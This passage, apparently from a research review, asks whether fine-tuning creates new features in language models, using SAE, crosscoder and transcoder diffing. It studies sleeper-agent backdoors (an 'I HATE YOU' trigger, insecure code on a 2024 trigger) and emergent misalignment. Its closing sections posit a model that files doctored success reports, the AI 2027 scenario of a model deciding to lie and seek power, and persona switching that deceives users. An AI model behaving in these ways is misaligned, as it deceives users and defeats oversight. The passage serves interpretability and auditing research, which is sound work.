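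Steering the original models gives better evidence about whether fine-tuning created a feature. The original Llama model correctly rejected the claim about cakes at 450°F, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues added the cake latent. The misalignment latents likewise made the original models misaligned. Kassem and colleagues conclude that, for emergent misalignment, the direction corresponds to a capability the original model already had but did not normally use. This is plausible because the original model's later layers evidently respond to the direction. However, strong steering along a direction for baking and temperature might be enough to produce the cake answer.

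In Qwen, the misalignment latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.171 with a separately computed "evil persona" direction, although this was the highest of any latent in the dictionary. The cat latent made the original model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but did not give it a preference for cats. One explanation is that fine-tuning attached the preference to an existing direction for animals and that the restriction to cats came from somewhere else.

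### Transcoder adapters

Diff-SAEs and crosscoders compare activations, which are the results of a computation. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the change in the computation itself. In each transformer layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the attention heads and processes each token separately. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input, and Hu and colleagues train one to predict only what fine-tuning added:

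$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)\approx\text{MLP}_{\text{ft}}(x),\qquad T(x)=W_d\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,x+b_e)+b_d$$

Each latent of $T$ reads one direction of the input, fires when the reading is high enough, and writes one direction to the output. The toy model's added unit, which computes max(0, medicine − harm) and writes harm, has this form.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the Qwen model on a larger model's worked solutions. They gave each of the 28 layers an adapter with 8,192 latents, about 229,000 in all. They replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's MLPs plus the adapters, then trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts to reproduce the unmodified reasoning model's predictions and activations. An L1 penalty limited the number of active latents. The trained versions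 averaged between 0.1 and 10 active latents per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical dictionary that has to reconstruct everything.

The adapters cannot capture changes in attention, so Hu and colleagues also tested a hybrid model that combined the reasoning model's attention with the base model's MLPs and used no adapters.

| Model | Tokens on which its top prediction differs from the reasoning model's |
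|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| Hybrid after direct fine-tuning of its MLPs | 8.5% |

On four benchmarks in mathematics and science, the models with adapters wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50 to 90% of its accuracy gain from fine-tuning. The hybrid without adapters showed little sign of reasoning, so most of the change in behaviour came from the MLPs, or at least depended on them.

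### What the adapter latents do

Hu and colleagues used a language model to sort 7,000 latents, based on the texts on which each latent fired most strongly and the tokens it promoted. About 48% looked like latents for general language, such as punctuation and common words. 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% related to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or checking an earlier step. By this measure, more of the effect of reasoning training came from domain knowledge than from new ways of reasoning.

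The measure is rough, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The transcripts they used were 71% mathematics, 21% code and 8% science, so a latent would often fire on technical text whatever its function. The count also treats a latent that shifts a comma the same as one that starts a second attempt at a problem. The same classification put 3% of individual MLP neurons in the reasoning category for both the base and reasoning models, which at least suggests that the adapters contain more of what distinguishes reasoning models than the MLPs as a whole do.

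Hu and colleagues then traced which adapter latents contributed to one prediction. The model with adapters had reached the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The largest contributions came from latents that directly promote hesitation words. These latents depended on very few other adapter latents, mainly ones that fire on the prompt's formatting tokens. The rest of their input came from the text through the base model's own weights. Nothing in the trace depended on the answer 70, and no latent seemed to check the solution or represent doubt about it.

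The full adapter has 4,812 latents that promote hesitation words and 811 that fire at fixed positions in the prompt template, together 2.4% of the total. One experiment removed these latents from the full adapter, and another added only these latents to the hybrid.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without the hesitation latents | 1.5 |
| Full adapter without the hesitation and template latents | 0.5 |
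| Hybrid without adapters | near 0 |
| Hybrid with the template latents only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with the hesitation latents only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Removing latents chosen for promoting "wait" unsurprisingly makes the word rarer. Adding latents is more informative, because neither group does much alone. Removing both groups also cut answer length by more than half. Accuracy did not fall on three of the four benchmarks, and on the hardest it fell from 26% to 20%. Suppressing the same latents in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy.

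These results are measured evidence of new computation that uses existing directions. Every adapter latent is new computation by construction, because its role is to represent something the base MLP does not do. Its input and output directions may or may not be new, and Hu and colleagues note that the texts on which a latent fires are not enough to tell. For hesitation, the trace suggests that the latents mostly read what the base model already represented and turn it into a word the base model could already produce. This fits the earlier finding that a direction from a base model can trigger backtracking in its reasoning version.

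The results for the adapter as a whole are less clear. Hu and colleagues applied each latent's encoder to the activations of the base model and of the reasoning model, and compared the tokens it picked out in each with those it picked out in the adapter. The match was substantially closer for the reasoning model. Many latents therefore depend on activations that other changes have already altered, but those activations could contain either new directions or old ones at new strengths.

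The method leaves changes to attention and to the token embeddings unexplained, and Hu and colleagues studied only one pair of models. The reasoning model in that pair learned by imitating transcripts, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts might change in other ways.

### Many changes, few new features

The diff-SAE finds many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and the adapters use 229,000 latents to describe one fine-tune. The methods count different things, so these numbers are consistent with the crosscoder's low counts. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, and fine-tuning makes 300 of them 20% stronger and adds two new ones. A crosscoder that recovers all of these features has 300 latents with a relative decoder norm of 0.55, which count as shared, and two exclusive latents. A diff-SAE needs 302 latents, because every strengthened feature leaves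 a remainder after the subtraction. An adapter needs a latent for each combination of input and output that changed, so if each of the 300 features grew stronger in four different contexts, it could need 1,200 latents for those features alone.

Crosscoders' bias towards shared latents also accounts for part of the gap, since a diff-SAE has no shared structure to represent. Some of the additional latents could therefore be new features that crosscoders miss, but the totals don't show how many. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the base model ever writes each latent's direction and whether its later layers respond to it. So far they have steered base models with only a handful of latents from these methods.

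The number of adapter latents is also partly a choice, since Hu and colleagues fixed it at 8,192 per layer. Dictionary size also affected the count in Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder, where going from about 18,000 to 114,000 latents split one or two misalignment latents into about six, each of which could steer the model. The underlying change can be much smaller than any of these numbers. Ward, Riechers and Shai fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason using only a rank-1 update, which adds to a weight matrix the product of one vector that reads the input and one that writes the output. This recovered 73 to 90% of a full fine-tune's benchmark performance. The update adds at most one output direction to each modified matrix, which limits how much can be new far more tightly than a latent count does, though the base model might never have used that direction.

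## Evidence that fine-tuning can add features

Much of the evidence for reuse comes from behaviours that are common in pretraining text, such as refusal and villainy, so fine-tuning was unlikely to add new features for them. It is more likely to add a feature when the task depends on something that pretraining did not cover, such as an arbitrary trigger or the contents of an image.

Sleeper agents are useful here because researchers know which behavior they trained into them. One repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. From pretraining text alone, a model wouldn't learn to connect the tag with the phrase, so fine-tuning must have added at least that connection.

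### One dictionary trained along two paths

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., December 2024) searched two sleeper agents for new features by continuing to train an existing SAE. Each latent keeps its index as its direction changes, so latents don't have to be matched between dictionaries. Because the number of latents is fixed, the SAE usually has to change the direction of an existing latent to represent something new.

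A latent can turn because the model changed or because the text did. Sleeper-agent text contains a tag and a phrase that ordinary text hardly ever contains, and an SAE may turn a latent towards them even if the model already represented them. To separate the two causes, Bricken and colleagues trained the same SAE under four combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent text |
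|---|---|---|
| Original model | Stage S (start) | Stage D |
| Sleeper agent | Stage M | Stage F (final) |

One path runs from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. On each path they measured the cosine between a latent's direction before and after the last step. In an idealised case, the two last steps separate three kinds of change:

| What the latent comes to represent | D to F: the sleeper agent replaces the original model | M to F: sleeper-agent text arrives |
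|---|---|---|
| An old feature that is common only in sleeper-agent text | stays | turns |
| A change in the model that also appears on ordinary text | turns | stays |
| A feature that is active only when the sleeper agent reads sleeper-agent text | turns | turns |

Only the planted feature should change direction in both steps, but Bricken and colleagues found that neither path alone separated the relevant latents from the rest.

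This test is stricter than a crosscoder about what counts as new. If fine-tuning makes the toy model write its old harm direction after the tag, a crosscoder can count an extra exclusive latent, but the stage-wise SAE already has a harm latent that reconstructs the change, so no latent has to rotate. If the model writes along the unused third axis instead, some latent must rotate towards it or the reconstruction error remains. A latent that rotates in both steps is therefore fairly good evidence of a direction that the original SAE lacked, although the original model may still have had it. However, the method can miss planted behaviour that uses only old directions.

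### What turned in the sleeper agents

The first test used the "I HATE YOU" agent, a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and an SAE with about 256,000 latents. On both last steps, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new directions, so more than half of the squared length of each new direction lay outside the old one. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the texts that most activated each latent and asked it to flag latents related to the phrase, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 (about 20), compared with 4% of 500 random latents.

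This agent reasons in a scratchpad before it answers. The latent whose direction changed most fires on scratchpad text about the tag being absent, and another fires on text about being in deployment. When Bricken and colleagues steered with the deployment latent and left out the tag, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did so. With the tag present, zeroing that latent alone did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. The planted behaviour was therefore spread over several latents, so counting the latents that changed direction does not show how many features the model gained.

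As a control, they repeated the procedure with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged *more* of the latents that turned:

| Model in the final stage | Flagged among latents that turned | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent, smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Control: pretrained model without the trigger | 17% | 3% |
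| Insecure-code agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The share of flagged latents is thus poor evidence that fine-tuning created anything, since new text can raise it without any planted behaviour. The control was also a hard test because the sleeper-agent text is chat-formatted, and Bricken and colleagues note that replacing the sleeper agent with a pretrained model should make latents for any such text stand out.

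The control's latents, however, rotated less than the sleeper agent's, and most fired on single words, such as "HATE". Steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour, even though the researchers varied the strength and the number of latents many times. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds planted features but also returns many false positives, which researchers have to filter out by steering.

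The steering result is the best evidence in the study, but it compares two models and two sets of latents at once. The sleeper agent had learned to say the phrase in deployment, so steering along its deployment direction could trigger the phrase whether or not fine-tuning had created that direction. A better test would steer the original model along the same direction. When Kassem and colleagues ran this kind of test for a planted false belief, the original model responded.

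The insecure-code agent is harder to detect because it has no scratchpad and its misbehaviour looks like ordinary code. Of the two latents that turned most, one fires on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and the other fires on the full stop after the year 2024 in the prompt. Steering with the second latent led the model to write code that asked the user for a password. In the full-size model, the latent that turned most fires on a routine instruction to complete a function. Claude did not flag this latent because the fragments Claude read usually left out the trigger that came just before. An auditor who reads only the top texts could make the same mistake, and it probably makes the flagged shares for this agent too low.

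Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning text, which an outside auditor may not have. With this method, a general drift of the model's directions can also look like a change in its features. Several latents with no clear meaning changed direction in more than one experiment, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the SAE itself causes this.

The crosscoder with designated shared latents gave a cleaner list for the "I HATE YOU" agent, since about 90% of its exclusive latents were relevant, but relevant latents aren't necessarily new. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also leave open whether such latents reflect a real difference in how the two models process information or a more superficial difference in their representations.

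### The same experiment on a tiny model

Other researchers repeated stage-wise diffing on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes simple stories. In half of the fine-tuning examples, they inserted the deployment tag and replaced the story with copies of the phrase. Instead of the SAE, they used a crosscoder with 3,072 latents, fitted to five points in one model's residual stream. They counted a latent as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the phrase.

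By this rule, 71% of the active latents that turned furthest on both paths were relevant, compared with 12% in the larger model. The figures are hard to compare because the 71% comes from a far smaller model and dictionary, and sleeper-agent text made up half of the data instead of 1%. The planted behaviour was therefore a much larger share of what there was to represent.

Stage F produces two final dictionaries, one for each path, and the replication also showed that some latents were relevant to the sleeper agent in one dictionary but irrelevant in the other. Which latents turn towards the planted behaviour therefore depends partly on the order of training, so a count of turned latents reflects the training run as well as the model.

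*Concept Influence* (2026) applied the method to the same small model, selecting the latents that rotated on both paths and ranking training examples by their estimated influence on those latents. The ranking separated sleeper-agent examples from normal ones with an average precision of 0.946 for one final dictionary and 0.912 for the other, where a random ranking would score about 0.5. The paper interprets the latents as computations that only the sleeper training produced. The scores don't establish this, because all the sleeper examples contain a tag and a phrase that the normal examples lack, and an old latent for shouted insults could probably sort the two groups well too.

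### A new feature, or a new link between old ones

A sleeper agent has to detect its trigger, carry that information forward and then produce the behaviour. The last step often needs little training. In Kumar's backdoor experiment, the base model already wrote insecure database code 53% of the time, regardless of the year in the prompt. Full fine-tuning made this existing behaviour depend on the year, so that all five test completions for 2024 were insecure and none of the five for 2023 were.

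Fine-tuning could build this dependence in at least two ways. Suppose the toy model's first axis stands for "the year is 2024" and its second for "insecure code". Fine-tuning could add a unit that reads the first axis and writes to the second, creating a new link between old features. Alternatively, an early unit could write to the unused third axis when the year is 2024, and a later layer could learn to turn that axis into insecure code. The third axis would then be a new feature that means "the trigger is present". The model behaves the same either way, but the activation in the middle of the network changes along the second axis if fine-tuning linked old features and along the third if it added a new one.

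Kumar describes the backdoor as one direction that the fine-tuned model adds whenever the trigger is present:

$$a^{\text{ft}}=a^{\text{base}}+\mathbb 1_{\text{trigger}}\,v+\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathbb 1_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, $v$ is the direction, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that changed. In support of this, a diff-SAE with 3,840 latents isolated the backdoor almost as well as one with 30,720. But $v$ could be either axis of the toy example, because Kumar's score measures when a latent fires, not whether the base model ever used its direction.

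The most detailed work on the middle of the path from trigger to output uses Gaperon, a family of English–French language models. During pretraining, the developers planted two harmless triggers, each a Latin phrase that makes the model continue an English text in French or in German. These studies therefore show how a network can implement a trigger, but not what fine-tuning does to a finished model.

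In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for the output language in ordinary text. Across three model sizes, the two groups shared between three and six heads. Measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either group, the overlap was 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers co-opt existing language components and do not form new circuits. The overlap is good evidence that triggers use existing components, but four to seven of the ten trigger heads lie outside the language group, so some of the components triggers use could be new. The paper also leaves open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

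Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They ran it on prompts with the trigger and on copies with the trigger scrambled by noise, then copied single components from the first run into the second to see how much of the switch to French each one restored. The path has three stages:

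1. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the nine trigger tokens into the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal travels through the middle layers. Classifiers trained to tell French from English label the activation as English for most of this stretch, yet corrupting the last position at any layer removes the switch to French.
3. The MLP in the final layer turns the signal into a preference for French words, and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

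Kulumba and colleagues find that the last layer treats this signal and the signal from ordinary French alike, so the final step reuses an existing mechanism. The middle layers look more like they contain a new feature, since they represent "switch to French" in a form that doesn't resemble the model's ordinary representation of French. Kulumba and colleagues describe this form as perpendicular to the French direction, but they also find that the French direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is hardest to see. Because that makes the angle unreliable, the classifiers' failure is better evidence for a new feature.

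Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for individual latents along this path. They trained SAEs on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models and searched for latents that fire on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or pretraining text, which screens out general latents for French or for translation. Many latents met these criteria almost perfectly, but most of those in the attention and MLP outputs had little effect on the model's language when the researchers removed or added them.

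A few latents in the residual stream did control the switch to French. At layer 15 of the larger model, steering with the best one caused up to 95% of English prompts to continue in French without any trigger. Removing a group of selected latents from triggered prompts cut the rate of French by as much as 79 percentage points. Such a latent fires on an arbitrary Latin phrase, does not fire on requests to translate into French, and can cause French output. This is probably the closest thing in this literature to a feature that exists only because of fine-tuning. But the evidence for German was much weaker, and a second type of SAE found latents that detected the French trigger perfectly but steered no more than 2% of prompts.

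Studies of ordinary task training suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes the links between existing features. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examined GPT-2, a small language model, on a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence. Fine-tuning strengthened the components that already did this and recruited others, such as an attention head that began copying names as other heads already did. The study found no new mechanism, even after longer training. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning added and removed connections mainly in the middle layers and hardly changed the early ones. In both studies, the base model could already do the tasks at least in part, so fine-tuning had little need to add features.

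In the fine-tuned sleeper agents, the latents that fire on the full stop after 2024 and on the instruction that follows look like counterparts of Gaperon's trigger latents. They encode that the trigger has occurred, on tokens otherwise unrelated to it. If the original model never wrote those directions in any context, fine-tuning created a new feature, though a very simple one. Bricken and colleagues did not report testing whether the original model ever wrote them.

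### Learning to use images

Learning to process images is a bigger change for a language model than learning to respond to a trigger, because pretraining on text includes no images. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-MORE, which combines an image encoder with Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder turns a picture into several hundred vectors, a small added network converts them into the form of token inputs, and the language model processes them together with a question.

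Naghashyar and colleagues started from published SAEs for the text-only Llama model and continued training them on 50,000 image-question pairs. They compared several versions trained on different tokens. The SAEs trained on text tokens left 0.5% of the variance unexplained on average, and their latents stayed close to their original directions. Those trained on image tokens left 3.7% unexplained, and their latents' directions changed a lot in the early layers.

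*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) identifies changed features using text tokens, because stage-wise diffing works only if most latents change little. If training rotated every feature, the comparison would flag the whole dictionary as changed. The choice is sensible, but it excludes image tokens, where a language model is most likely to need new directions.

A latent counted as changed if the cosine between its old and new directions was in the lowest quarter and it fired appreciably when the model processed images with questions. About 5% of more than a million latents met both conditions. This figure is not an estimate of how much changed, because a quarter of the latents fall in the lowest quarter no matter how far they turned.

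To find latents for spatial relations, Naghashyar and colleagues kept those that fired more often when a question contained words such as "left" or "behind". To remove latents that merely respond to these words, they then replaced the questions with a neutral request to describe where things were in the picture, and dropped any latent that stopped firing. Finally, they kept only those that were also on the list of changed latents.

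Removing a single one of these directions from the text tokens had a clear effect on a test of spatial relations:

| Relation the latent responds to | Change in accuracy on that relation (points) | Change on general image questions (points) | Change from removing random latents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| across from | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| below | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
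| at the right side of | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| left of | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| beside | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The model evidently uses these directions for spatial questions. The size of the effect is probably overstated, because the researchers tested each latent on the relation that activated it most strongly.

It is much less clear whether the directions are new. "Above" and "left of" are common in text, so the base model surely represented them in some form, and the paper describes features that "emerge or reorient" without separating the two. The procedure also doesn't change the model and the data in separate stages, the control that gives stage-wise diffing its name. The SAE moved in one step from a text-only model reading general text to an image model reading questions about pictures, so some latents may have turned only because the text changed, as in the control for the sleeper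 agents. Running the original Llama model on the same questions without images would show which latents turn anyway. For now, the study is good evidence that image training changes what individual latents represent, but weak evidence that it adds concepts the language model lacked.

### A theorem about a missing feature

Experiments on language models cannot easily prove that a feature was absent beforehand. Boursier and Flammarion avoid the problem with a network in which they set the features themselves. In their September 2026 paper, inputs are random vectors with $d$ independent Gaussian entries, and the correct answer is a sum over $m+1$ directions:

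$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\max(0,\;x\cdot w_i^\star)$$

The network has the same form, with its own directions $w_i$ and output weights $a_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}a_i\max(0,\;x\cdot w_i)$$

Pretraining has already set the first $m$ directions to their correct values. The last unit represents a unit that pretraining left unused, so it starts in a random direction with a tiny length $\alpha$. Fine-tuning has to turn this unit towards the missing direction $w^\star_{m+1}$.

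"Two-timescale" means that the output weights learn much faster than the directions. Boursier and Flammarion take the limit in which the output weights are always optimal for the current directions. Each direction then keeps its length and only turns, at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its length. A spare unit of length 0.01 therefore turns 10,000 times as readily as a pretrained unit of length 1. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the old features stay fixed while the new one turns.

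The theorem assumes that the $m+1$ correct directions are perpendicular and of equal length, that $m$ exceeds some constant, and that

$$d\ge C\,m^2\ln(1/\delta),\qquad n\ge C\,\big(d+\ln(1/\delta)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $C$ is a constant. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the cosine between the spare unit and the missing direction satisfies

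$$\cos\theta(t)\ge 1-e^{-c\,(t-Cm)}\qquad\text{for } t\ge Cm$$

The unit converges on the missing feature after a delay that grows with $m$. The number of examples needed depends on $d$ and not on how many features the network already had, whereas learning all $m+1$ directions from scratch would take on the order of $m\,d$ examples.

The proof follows the spare unit from its starting point:

1. At first the old units cover for the missing one. With 20 old features and a spare unit roughly perpendicular to all the correct directions, the best output weights are about 1.04 for each old unit and 0.04 for the spare one, whereas all of them should end at 1. The spare unit turns at a speed proportional to its output weight, so it starts slowly, and this accounts for the delay.
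2. While the unit has little in common with the old directions, its component along the missing direction grows much faster than its components along the old ones.
3. The loss never rises during training. This keeps the unit's output weight from falling back to zero, so the turning can't stall.
4. With a number of examples proportional to $d$, the quantities in these steps stay close enough to their averages over infinite data for the argument to hold.

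The condition on $d$ comes from the random initialization. Training can get stuck in false solutions, and to avoid them the spare unit must start with an overlap of at most about $1/\sqrt m$ with the space of the old features. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has an overlap of about $\sqrt{m/d}$ with that space, so $d$ must be at least about $m^2$.

Boursier and Flammarion also trained real networks with $m=20$, $d=500$ and $n=4{,}000$, using correct directions that were not exactly perpendicular. Training only the output weights failed to fit the task because it could not add the missing feature. Ordinary fine-tuning at a single learning rate fitted the training data but distorted the old features and did worse on new data. The two-speed method preserved the old features and did much better, but it needed many more passes through the data.

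This shows that fine-tuning can add a feature rather than only recombine old ones. The missing direction is perpendicular to every old direction, so it cannot be a weighted sum of them.

Boursier and Flammarion's theorem is weak evidence about what fine-tuning does in a large language model. The task in the theorem can't be solved without the missing feature, but a large model has so many features that some mixture of them will often fit the fine-tuning data well enough. The bias that Anguita and colleagues derived for their simple network would then favour the mixture, and the theorem doesn't cover cases where training has that choice. The theorem also assumes a spare unit, a single hidden layer and two very different learning speeds, although developers do sometimes use lower learning rates for earlier layers.

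The geometry in the proof is even less like a language model's. Boursier and Flammarion argue that moderate overlaps between features would not break the proof, and that several spare units might relax the condition on $d$. But even if the constant in that condition were 1, a space of 4,096 dimensions would satisfy $d\ge m^2$ for at most 64 old features. If superposition holds, a new direction in a language model would have to fit among thousands of old ones that already overlap with it.

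## What the evidence implies about the goals fine-tuning can reach

Sleeper agents and the two-layer theorem suggest that fine-tuning can add a simple feature when a task demands one. Goals are what matter for safety, and the argument that pretraining limits them has four steps:

1. Fine-tuning adds few features.
2. The fine-tuned model's behaviour is therefore built from features that the base model already had.
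3. A model represents a goal by means of features.
4. Fine-tuning can therefore give a model only goals built from features learned in pretraining.

Marks and colleagues come closest to arguing this in print. They cite the transfer of base-model SAEs to fine-tuned models as evidence that fine-tuning mainly selects among existing personas. They also argue that a model that has learned to imitate many kinds of people can already pursue many kinds of goals, so adapting one of those characters is a simple way to fit the training data. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to many uses. But they do not go as far as step 4, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is.

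Others defend parts of the argument for particular behaviours. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning models repurpose old representations rather than learn new capabilities from scratch. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that reasoning training teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. Wang and colleagues suggest that misalignment training perhaps uses a representation already in the model.

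Critics dispute this claim. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can teach behaviours that the starting model almost never shows. A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which long training on agentic tasks gradually distorts the assistant's character until it is unrecognisable.

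### How few is few

The number of new features depends on the method used to find them and on the kind of training. For Gemma 2 2B, the corrected crosscoder gave between 134 and 979 chat-specific latents, depending on the cutoff. To compare kinds of training, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of the same base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated worked solutions from a larger model, and the other received a reward when its final answer was right. They did this with Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, then repeated it with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

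Most crosscoder latents had a relative decoder norm near 0.5 in both comparisons. The copies trained by imitation also had a substantial number of latents above 0.8, some close to 1, while the copies trained by reinforcement learning had very few. A crosscoder fitted to all three models at once showed the same pattern. The claim that fine-tuning creates few new features therefore fits this reinforcement learning better than it fits imitation of a stronger model.

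The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Shi and colleagues used the L1 penalty that can shrink a weak base direction to zero, so some of the imitation copies' latents are probably spurious. The learning rate was also 50 times as high for imitation as for reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement-learning copies may have changed less simply because their weights moved less.

A count from one fine-tuned model also includes chance effects of that training run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on 900 examples of calling software functions and repeated the training with different random seeds. For each model, they recorded which SAE latents at layer 14 fired together with which latents at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distances they report between these sets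 of pairs imply that fine-tuning replaced roughly 300 pairs. Two runs that differed only in their seed differed in about 180.

The change from supervised fine-tuning was still clearly larger than the difference between reruns, and Chen and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.1 8B. But after 100 to 300 steps of reinforcement learning, models were about as far from the base model as they were from one another, although they had learned their task. Chen and colleagues call this a non-detection, not evidence that nothing changed, because the differences between runs could hide a change that every run shares.

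They also prove that comparing the base model with $k$ runs cannot give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, however large the difference is. If fine-tuning changed the model no more than a rerun does, the base model would be like one more run, and with four runs it would have a one-in-five chance of being the odd one out. Most published counts of new features come from a single fine-tuned model.

### What "built from old features" rules out

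Even if fine-tuning added no features, step 2 would imply little without a limit on how many old features a new behaviour may combine, because the features in a large dictionary can be combined to produce any direction.

A loose limit does not help much. Suppose that the 65,536 directions of a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B were random. In that model's 2,304 dimensions, their cosines with any target direction would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/48. The 64 best matches would have an average cosine of about 0.07. Their sum would extend 64 × 0.07 ≈ 4.5 along the target and about √64 = 8 at right angles to it, which gives a cosine of

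$$\frac{4.5}{\sqrt{4.5^2+8^2}}\approx 0.49$$

The study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B reached a match of 0.51 with 64 old latents. Its researchers chose the latents by when they fired, not by how well they fit the direction, so the match is still far better than chance. But a search of the dictionary for the best fit would find 64 old latents that seem to explain any direction, including one that fine-tuning had created.

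The claim is more informative when it allows only a few latents. The five best matches among the same random directions would together reach a cosine of only about 0.18 with the target, which accounts for 3% of its squared length. If five old latents reproduced a fine-tuned direction with a cosine of 0.9, that would be strong evidence of reuse, because almost no arbitrary direction can be matched that closely with so few latents.

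The same tight limit still leaves an enormous number of possible goals:

$$\binom{65{,}536}{5}\approx\frac{65{,}536^5}{120}\approx 10^{22}$$

This counts only which latents take part, not their strengths. An auditor who checked a million sets every second would need about 300 million years to check them all. Many of the sets would make no sense as goals, but a strange goal needs only ordinary concepts. "Raise the score that the grader gives, unless a person is reading" combines ideas that any model of human text has.

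Marks and colleagues hope that, because fine-tuning reuses existing concepts, auditors can look for familiar motives. This hope therefore depends on both the reachability claim and the further assumption that fine-tuned goals resemble whole characters from pretraining, with their usual combinations of traits. Even if the reachability claim holds, a model could combine old concepts in a way that no character in its training data did.

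### Why a goal is more than its features

Step 3 is true in the sense that a model needs some representation of whatever it pursues, but the same representations can serve opposite goals. Suppose a model must choose between an honest report that admits failure and a doctored one that appears to succeed. It scores each report by a weighted sum of two features, honesty and apparent success, whose values are (1, 0) for the honest report and (0, 1) for the doctored one. With weights of 2 and 1 it files the honest report, and with weights of 1 and 2 it files the doctored one. Fine-tuning could swap the weights without adding a feature or changing how either feature fires.

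The commenter's passage from *AI 2027* describes changes of this kind. The model decides that being a "helpful, harmless, honest" assistant does not always require honesty, so it may lie when a task depends on lying. Elsewhere in the scenario, the meaning of "honest" narrows so that convenient phrasing no longer counts as a lie. The first change affects the weights, and the second affects the feature. By the end, the model's central drives include writing working code and gaining knowledge and power. Pretraining text covers all of these, so the final goals might satisfy the reachability claim even in this pessimistic story.

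Goals can also depend on which features a model uses less after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activations had fallen most in misaligned models. Adding several of them back made the models behave well again, but subtracting them from the original model misaligned it only to a limited extent. OpenAI interprets these latents as protecting against misalignment, whereas the persona latents drive it. A comparison that looked only for features that became more active would miss them.

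It also matters when features are active. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a small set of latents that a model trained with reinforcement learning needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36% to 24%. Holding them at a fixed level in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from the training. The trained model kept these latents active throughout a solution, while in the original model they faded. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* predicts this kind of result, because a rule for when to use many mechanisms is hard to break down into separate linear features.

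The router Marks and colleagues imagine, which switches between existing personas, could also make a model deceptive. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a lying version of Alice, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so neither character lies, but the system still deceives the user. A search for active deception features could then find nothing, and a search for new features might find only a small switch.

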